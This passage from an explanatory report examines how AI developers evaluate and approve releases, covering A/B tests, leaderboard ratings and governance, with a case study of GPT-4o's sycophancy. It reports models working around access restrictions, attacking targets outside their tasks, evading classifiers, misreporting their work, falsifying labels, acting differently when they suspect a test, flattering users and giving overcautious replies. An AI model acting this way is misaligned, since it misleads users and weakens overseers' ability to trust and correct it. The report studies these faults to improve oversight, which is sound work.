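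The company could look for the harm directly, but it would need a bigger test. If the old version harms 0.07% of users and the new one 0.14%, two groups of 10,000 would contain about 7 and 14 cases, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The company would need about 34,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need a reliable way to recognise a case, which a thumbs-up doesn't provide.

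A/B tests can measure specific faults if someone grades the conversations for those faults. In early A/B tests of GPT-5's main model, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. But a short test will miss harm that takes months to appear, such as a café closing in its first winter.

OpenAI did not name any A/B result that would automatically stop a release, although a company has a commercial reason not to release a version that users dislike. Since May 2025, OpenAI has been committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B test looks good.

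### Behaviour results from OpenAI

By late 2026 the large developers were publishing many more results on behaviour, especially for models that carry out long tasks with tools. The table gives some of OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor. Lower is better in every row, and the first three rows show results at maximum reasoning effort.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
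|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by Codex's automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated Codex tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

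Astra also gave more honest accounts of its work than Sol. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often. OpenAI picked difficult cases for most of these tests, so the rates are much higher than users would normally see.

The last row is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, had each model continue them in a simulation, and used another model to flag misbehaviour. A flag was serious if a reasonable user would not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 of these flags and Astra 34. The difference of 39 is nearly four times its standard error of about 10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This method can detect rare failures, unlike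 the average preference in an A/B test, because it counts individual failures in a large sample. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol in the simulation.

The main doubt about these results is that a model may behave better when it identifies a possible test. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but a model can identify a possible test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

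Outside testers were more cautious. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had only three days to test Astra. It found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, and 50.6% at the maximum, included a mention that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

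The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation that seemed to give it internet access by accident. Astra attacked open-source software outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often recognised that it might be in a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. The result still suggests that Astra follows an explicit limit much more reliably than one it has to infer.

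### Behaviour results from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's main test is an automated behavioural audit, which tests Claude in simulated situations, roughly 2,000 of them according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic claims the best scores of any model so far and says Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. However, a best score only compares the model with others, so customers can't use it to tell how often these faults will occur.

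A developer can overcorrect for sycophancy. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more of what it calls "wet blanket" responses. The café owner may now get a discouraging answer to a sound plan. A developer that tested only for flattery would count this change as an improvement.

Opus 5.5 also had a mixed result on requests to misuse its tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model compared, but refused malicious requests least often.

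Anthropic also monitors its models while its own staff use them. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate aim. Even at this low rate, ten million completions a day could include up to 1,000 such attempts.

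Despite good test results, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report, as its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains. It did so because it was more uncertain after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses cheating, overreach and specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a goal while missing its purpose. Google's figures show that hallucinations fell by more than two thirds and that the model was less likely to keep attempting tasks it could not do. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the report in his newsletter, thezvi, that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always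 won. He found this clearest in the sycophancy results. He also notes that Argon recognised that it was being tested much more often than earlier models did.

Tests by a competitor make this kind of selection harder. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own tests on each other's public models and published the results at the same time. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half, which covered sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. The exercise could not have stopped the models' release because they were already on the market.

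### How votes become a leaderboard

Developers also test candidates on public leaderboards. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models, and votes for one answer. Contrary Research explains that the site hides the models' names so that voters judge only the answers.

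LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models. It puts the scores on the scale familiar from chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons. The 52% in the A/B example corresponds to a lead of only 14 points.

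A high rating is valuable publicity. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, says that these scores now affect how people judge billions of dollars of investment. Visitors to the leaderboard also keep bringing new requests, so a developer can't prepare the answers in advance, as it could for a fixed test. But visitors vote on a short exchange, and the Meta study of preference data found that they often favoured agreement with moral claims that deserved correction.

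### Private tests of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how large companies used LMArena. The site let some providers test several unreleased models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

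The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the published results are an unbiased sample, and publishing only the best of many scores breaks that assumption. In the team's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The team also submitted models to the real site and found that identical models could receive different scores, so a company could raise its score by submitting one model twice and keeping the better result.

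If the scores of ten variants follow a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points from picking the highest would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. With 3,000 votes for each variant, chance errors have a standard deviation of only about six points, which would give a gain of roughly ten. The rest would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. New votes after release would remove the part of the gain due to chance, but the developer would still benefit from having had ten attempts to suit these voters.

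In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it planned improvements but disputed several of its critics' claims, including that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. LMArena put the share at 40.9%. This correction weakens the argument that the site neglected open models, but it doesn't affect the argument about choosing the best of many private scores. LMArena also argued that a provider who submits fewer versions than a competitor has not been treated unfairly. That is a reasonable reply about access to the site, but readers of the leaderboard still couldn't see how many versions a provider had tested to get a score.

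### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, one of the new models, which put it second on LMArena. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, a different model from the Maverick that developers could download. The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis.

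LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers, and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd.

Meta had said in its announcement that the version was experimental, and tuning a model for conversation is legitimate. The problem was that customers could not get the model whose rating they had seen. The gap between second and 32nd place also shows how much a developer can gain on a leaderboard by tuning for its voters, although it is unclear how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from tone.

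LMArena changed its policy after the episode to require fairer and more reproducible tests. In 2025 it also made "style control" the default for its text rankings. This adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma \cdot \Delta)}}$$

As before, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' scores. $\Delta$ is a list of differences between the two answers, such as how much longer answer A is or how many more headings it has, and $\gamma$ holds the weight that voters appear to give each difference. The formula attributes any advantage from length to $\gamma$ instead of to the model's score. Style control can't remove the appeal of flattery, which has no simple measure like a word count, and it doesn't account for the number of private attempts.

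### Signs that tests reward appeal over quality

A developer should be suspicious when a model improves much more in users' votes than on tests of correctness, as happened with the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained heavily on users' choices. The gap is a reason to read the conversations, though not proof of a fault, because a clearer answer can win votes without being more correct. If most of the candidate's lead in votes disappears after a correction for length and formatting, the developer has probably made the model wordier or tidier rather than more useful.

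Some testing practices can also be warning signs, such as entering a special version of the model on a leaderboard, changing the comparison model from one measure to the next, or running many variants and reporting only the best one. Inside the company, a similar warning sign is that staff explain away the experts' unease because the charts look good.

The most direct check is to separate the votes by whether the user had made a mistake. Suppose the user had made one in 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons, like the café owner with her column of costs. The new version wins 65% of these and 50.6% of the other 9,000, for the same 52% overall as before. Its lead is more than nine standard errors in the comparisons with a mistake, but only about one in the rest, where it could be chance. The company should then read the 1,000 pairs of answers to see whether the new version corrected the mistakes more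 kindly or just stopped mentioning them.

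## Who approves a release, and under which rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves whether a model's test results are good enough for release, with advice from their own safety staff and increasingly from outsiders. The companies' written rules and the new laws on advanced models deal mostly with catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and contain little that would stop a release because the model flatters people.

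### OpenAI's stages and committees

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's path to the public into three stages. During research, staff train, test and use the model in closed environments; during internal deployment, employees use it for practical work; and external deployment makes it available to customers. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI asks whether all its protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it will have. A model could be acceptable for OpenAI's own programmers, whom the company can watch closely, but unfit for the public.

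In a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still writing the framework.

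OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, lists several kinds of evidence for a release decision: fixed tests, observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments, and attempts by other AI agents to provoke bad behaviour. During reinforcement learning, staff also track how often monitors flag misbehaviour to help them decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

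OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, divides authority over a release among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees these decisions.

OpenAI's board has had some power to overrule management since the first version of the framework. In December 2023, ETV Bharat reported that leadership would decide and the board could reverse the decision. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. OpenAI had already said in 2024 that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment for o1.

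This arrangement gives the committee real power, but the committee depends on others to tell it about problems. The Safety Advisory Group is internal, so its members may find it hard to oppose a launch their chief executive wants. In its November post, OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves it room to choose which decisions the group sees.

In August 2026 OpenAI admitted that the safety rules in its framework were outdated and said it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November it still used the framework's existing levels to classify GPT-6.2.

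### OpenAI's outside assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would examine its safety work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's task is closest to preference tuning, because it will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment after post-training.

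The assessors report on the evidence and leave the release decision to OpenAI. Their value to the public therefore depends on what they can see and publish. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people on the project for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

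A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Critics said this was less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

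Von Arx's objection is serious because employees can point out problems that an assessor would not think to look for. For example, an assessor who received only scores and A/B results would have missed the testers' unease about GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Anthropic and the dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's rules have changed more than OpenAI's. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision on a release. They shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic,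 and the Trust can elect members of the company's board.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some of the old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, and that Anthropic could fall behind if it stopped alone, which it thought would be bad for safety. Anthropic therefore turned some protections, such as demanding security against theft of its models, into industry-wide recommendations. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

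The new policy added two kinds of document. A Risk Report assesses the company's overall risk, so it covers more than a system card. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding goals for safety work. By April, Anthropic had met two of these goals by launching ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how its data retention rules could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic's argument assumes that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and that being at the front gives it influence it would otherwise lose. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, offered some evidence for the second assumption in a December 2026 essay. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

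In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to build more powerful AI itself, and that it could set a good example from second place. He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in there, which would exaggerate how much those practices matter in recruitment. His main objection is that even the best current practice is badly inadequate as a standard.

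The case of OpenAI's outside assessors gives each side some support. It shows that a voluntary practice can spread between companies but lose much of its strictness. Altman made his promise after Anthropic made a similar one, so a competitor did follow the example. But the programme OpenAI announced two months later was narrower than the promise.

Anthropic's change also made its decisions harder to check. Under the old promise, an outsider could ask whether the required protections were in place and, if they weren't, whether the company had stopped. A Risk Report gives more information about the danger, but it doesn't set a fixed point at which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its competitors do.

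Later revisions strengthened outside review. Since April 2026 the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has rules on how reviewers are selected, what they can access and what they cover. These powers don't let the Trust stop a release by itself, but it can influence the company through the board.

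### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind also keeps the decision inside the company. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 lists the bodies that may approve a plan when a model comes close to a dangerous ability: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that has reached such an ability can go on general release only after the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate. The policy does not specify which body decides if they disagree.

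Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google combines automated tests with red teaming by specialist staff, and that its documents on Gemini assess content safety separately from advanced capabilities. The public safety report on Gemini 4 Argon contains test results and an assessment of severe risks. Such a report shows what Google concluded, but not how much the people involved disagreed.

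### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must have stronger protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it to customers. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

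OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, describes three tiers of ability in more detail. The table summarizes its definitions for two kinds of risk.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help similar to public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts |
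| 2 | Lets small organisations attack on a larger scale, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat itself when connected to equipment |

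OpenAI can't safely test these abilities by letting a model create a weapon, so it uses substitute tasks with pass marks set beforehand. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a threshold. After a high score, OpenAI looks at further evidence, such as tests by human experts, because the score alone doesn't prove that the model has reached the threshold. It treats any single measurement as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because better tools or prompts may bring out more later. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as if it had.

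A developer can still release a model that reaches a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol after finding that both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, as thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports from the system card. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI used the thresholds to determine which safeguards the models needed, and had to judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

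A commercial motive can affect the result through that judgement. A company can set the threshold for a dangerous ability before it has the scores, but no number defines "sufficiently" reduced risk. OpenAI says, though, that it documents why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

### Why developers test two versions

Developers measure dangerous abilities on a helpful-only model. If testers asked the release version how to make a dangerous virus and it refused, they couldn't tell whether it had the knowledge. Someone might later get past the refusal, so the developer needs to know what the model could then provide. Developers measure the safeguards on the version that customers will get, because a helpful-only model has no refusals to test.

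A simple calculation shows which part of the safety case depends on tuning. For one attempt by a malicious user, the probability that the user gets working help is roughly

$$P = c \times t \times f$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the model can provide working help, which developers measure using the helpful-only model. $t$ is the probability that the tuned model complies, and $f$ is the probability that the classifiers and other filters miss the exchange.

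If $c$ is 60%, $t$ is 2% and $f$ is 5% (invented values), the user succeeds in 0.06% of attempts. Without the tuning, $t$ would be 100% and the user would succeed in 3% of attempts, so tuning makes success 50 times less likely. The filters make it another 20 times less likely. If someone finds a way of wording requests that raises $t$ to 50%, the success rate rises to 1.5%, although the model's abilities and the filters haven't changed.

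If each attempt has a 0.06% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 45% chance of at least one success, so the developer also has to notice repeated attempts and close the account. The formula also understates the risk because it assumes that the refusals and the filters fail independently, when a cleverly disguised request may fool both.

OpenAI had to correct $t$ before releasing GPT-6.2. Its tests showed that the new models' refusals were easier to get round than before, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz notes that this only partly solved the problem. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove both protections, so the developer's safety case has to rest almost entirely on $c$ being low.

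The separation is less useful when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, such as disabling a monitor to finish a task. Tuning shapes that conduct directly, so the developer must test the release version and hope it behaves the same way in use. OpenAI says it relies more on alignment as access to a model widens, which makes these tests more important just before a public release.

Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models trying to look good. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the scores were more reliable for comparing two models than for estimating how often either would misbehave.

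### What the law requires at release

The laws below require developers to assess severe risks, publish or submit documents, and report serious incidents. None of them requires a government to approve a general-purpose model before release.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, must also test the models, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

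Harmful manipulation comes closest to sycophancy, but OpenAI interprets it as covering activities such as influence operations and election interference. A chatbot that praises a bad plan for a café would not count. OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The Act separately bans systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Extreme flattery might break that ban, but ordinary sycophancy probably would not.

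Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls California's SB 53 the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that publishes a framework and ignores it takes a legal risk.

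SB 53 covers only severe harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If flattering business advice from a model cost 100,000 people $20,000 each, they would lose $2 billion in total. The law would not treat that loss as a catastrophe, because it would come from 100,000 separate decisions instead of a single incident.

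New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Both laws address severe risks and do not set standards for sycophancy.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. OpenAI says its outside assessors help it meet these commitments, and their first projects concern hidden misbehaviour and the safeguards against it. The accord doesn't require companies to measure everyday flattery, though flattery might come up in Transluce's review of the alignment tests.

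Lawsuits over a model's everyday behaviour are more likely to rely on older, more general laws. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and preys on vulnerable people while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model.

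California's suit, filed in November, concerns an attack on another company by OpenAI's agents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law as the grounds. Such laws can cover conduct nobody foresaw when they were written, but a court usually acts only after the harm has occurred.

One bill, California's AB 1064, would have dealt with sycophancy directly. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, it would have kept children away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of, among other things, "validating the child over factual accuracy". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. For adults in particular, the main protection against the release of a sycophantic model is still the developer's own policy, such as OpenAI's May 2025 promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

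### A checklist for a published release decision

These questions are about how the company decided, because the outcome of a release isn't a reliable sign of how careful the decision was. A reader should be able to answer most of them from a system card or risk report.

1. **Did the developer test the right versions?** It should have measured dangerous abilities on a helpful-only model and safeguards on the version customers get. If it changed the model late, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2's refusals, it should have repeated the tests that the change could affect.
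2. **Did it set the thresholds before it had the results?** The document should also explain what the company does when it can't rule out that a model has crossed one.
3. **How much of the safety case rests on tuning?** Look for results with the filters on and off, and for attackers who could try many times. One overall success rate hides which protection did the work.
4. **Who advised, who decided, and did they agree?** A list of committees is not enough. If leaders rejected advice from safety staff, the company should give their reasons.
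5. **Could anyone without a stake in the launch date have stopped it?** That person or body must have received the evidence before the release, including doubts that didn't show up in the scores.
6. **What could outsiders see and publish?** A reader should know how long an outside test lasted, what access the testers had and whether the company removed anything from their report.
7. **Did the company test everyday behaviour, and could a bad result have stopped the release?** A sycophancy score in a table has little force if no result would have changed the decision.
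8. **What would make the company withdraw the model?** The decision should name the signs that would show it was wrong, the people watching for them and the version that would replace the model.

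## A release decision followed from start to end: GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and won its A/B test, but some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI published two accounts of the decision, and current and former employees later gave reporters another. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

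### OpenAI's account

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined them and tested the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

The offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good, so OpenAI launched the update despite the expert testers' unease. On 2 May OpenAI said it had considered holding the update back and that launching it was "the wrong call".

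The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. That Friday, OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that "subtle changes" made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. It listed no known limitations. Staff then spent two days monitoring how people used the update and what they said about it.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

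OpenAI gave its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In the longer post of 2 May, it described a more serious fault than excessive praise, saying that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

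### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Readers can't check most of what the anonymous employees said, but several of them confirmed some of the important details.

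According to these employees, engineers created many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and gave those to some users. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tested HH in its own conversations. A member told the Times that the team thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

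The accounts differ most on whether testers identified sycophancy before launch. OpenAI said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right, the specialists had identified it. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a formal test result. In that case, the company had the information but no procedure requiring the people deciding on the release to respond to it.

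Neither account names the person who made the final decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. In early 2023, when some colleagues questioned why usage mattered, he had started tracking how often people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

Sam Altman announced the update on 25 April as an improvement in "both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other users reported more dangerous answers, including praise for a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

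By Sunday the company had decided to return to GG, a version from late March. Altman then wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI restored GG anyway because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The release notes list no retrained version of GPT-4o between the rollback and GPT-5's release in August, only a change to its instructions about generating images. If the notes are complete, a version that Altman had called too sycophantic remained the default for about three more months.

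### Which training change OpenAI blamed

OpenAI was fairly sure that the new reward signal from users' votes and the update's other changes had together caused the problem, but much less sure how much each change contributed. It called its explanation an "early assessment", said that each change "may have played a part", and thought the votes had "likely" amplified the problem. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. The employees were firmer, saying that the teams that examined HH had found that training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

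As with the goblins, OpenAI's posts include no comparison with models trained without the suspected changes.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model designer who said that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night to remove much of the harm. Even if this worked, it wouldn't prove that the old prompt was the cause, because a new instruction can counteract behavior the model learned in training.

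The new votes signal also can't explain why GG was too flattering, since OpenAI said it added the signal in the April update. A likely reason is that engineers had already relied on users' choices to train earlier versions of GPT-4o, as The Wall Street Journal later reported. If so, withdrawing HH would have removed the latest increase in flattery but not the tendency behind it.

### What OpenAI promised, and whether it did it

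On 2 May OpenAI promised six changes to its release process. The table sets each beside the public evidence.

| Promise | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approve behaviour explicitly at each launch, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B test looks good | By 2026 some behaviour tests could stop a model even from reaching staff. The release notes to May 2026 record no chat model blocked over its personality, but a blocked model might never appear there | Adopted at least in part |
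| Add an optional "alpha" phase for interested users in some cases | The release notes to May 2026 mention no such phase | No sign of it |
| Give more weight to testers' impressions | Outsiders can't see how OpenAI weighs them | Unknown |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | OpenAI added a sycophancy test, measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of GPT-5, and added tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies | Largely kept |
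| Test better whether models follow the Model Spec | In October 2025 OpenAI scored models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three sensitive areas | Kept in those areas |
| Announce even subtle changes, with known limitations | The entries for voice mode and o3-pro in June 2025 list limitations, but OpenAI did not log some other changes when it made them | Partly kept |

OpenAI only partly kept the last promise, as two cases show. In early June 2025 it withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, after automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. It had released that version less than a week before, but the release notes record only the withdrawal. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering, and accidentally also reduced the longer setting that users could choose for hard questions. It recorded both changes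 on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake.

The o4-mini case is also evidence of progress, because OpenAI found a fault through monitoring and acted on it within days. But it withdrew the model only after release, though it had promised to stop such models beforehand.

In its post of 29 April, OpenAI also promised to let users choose among several default personalities, and it did. It said it would explore ways for the public to influence ChatGPT's default behaviour, and in September 2025 it changed parts of the Model Spec after collecting public comments. Its promise to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction is the hardest to check. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

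### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

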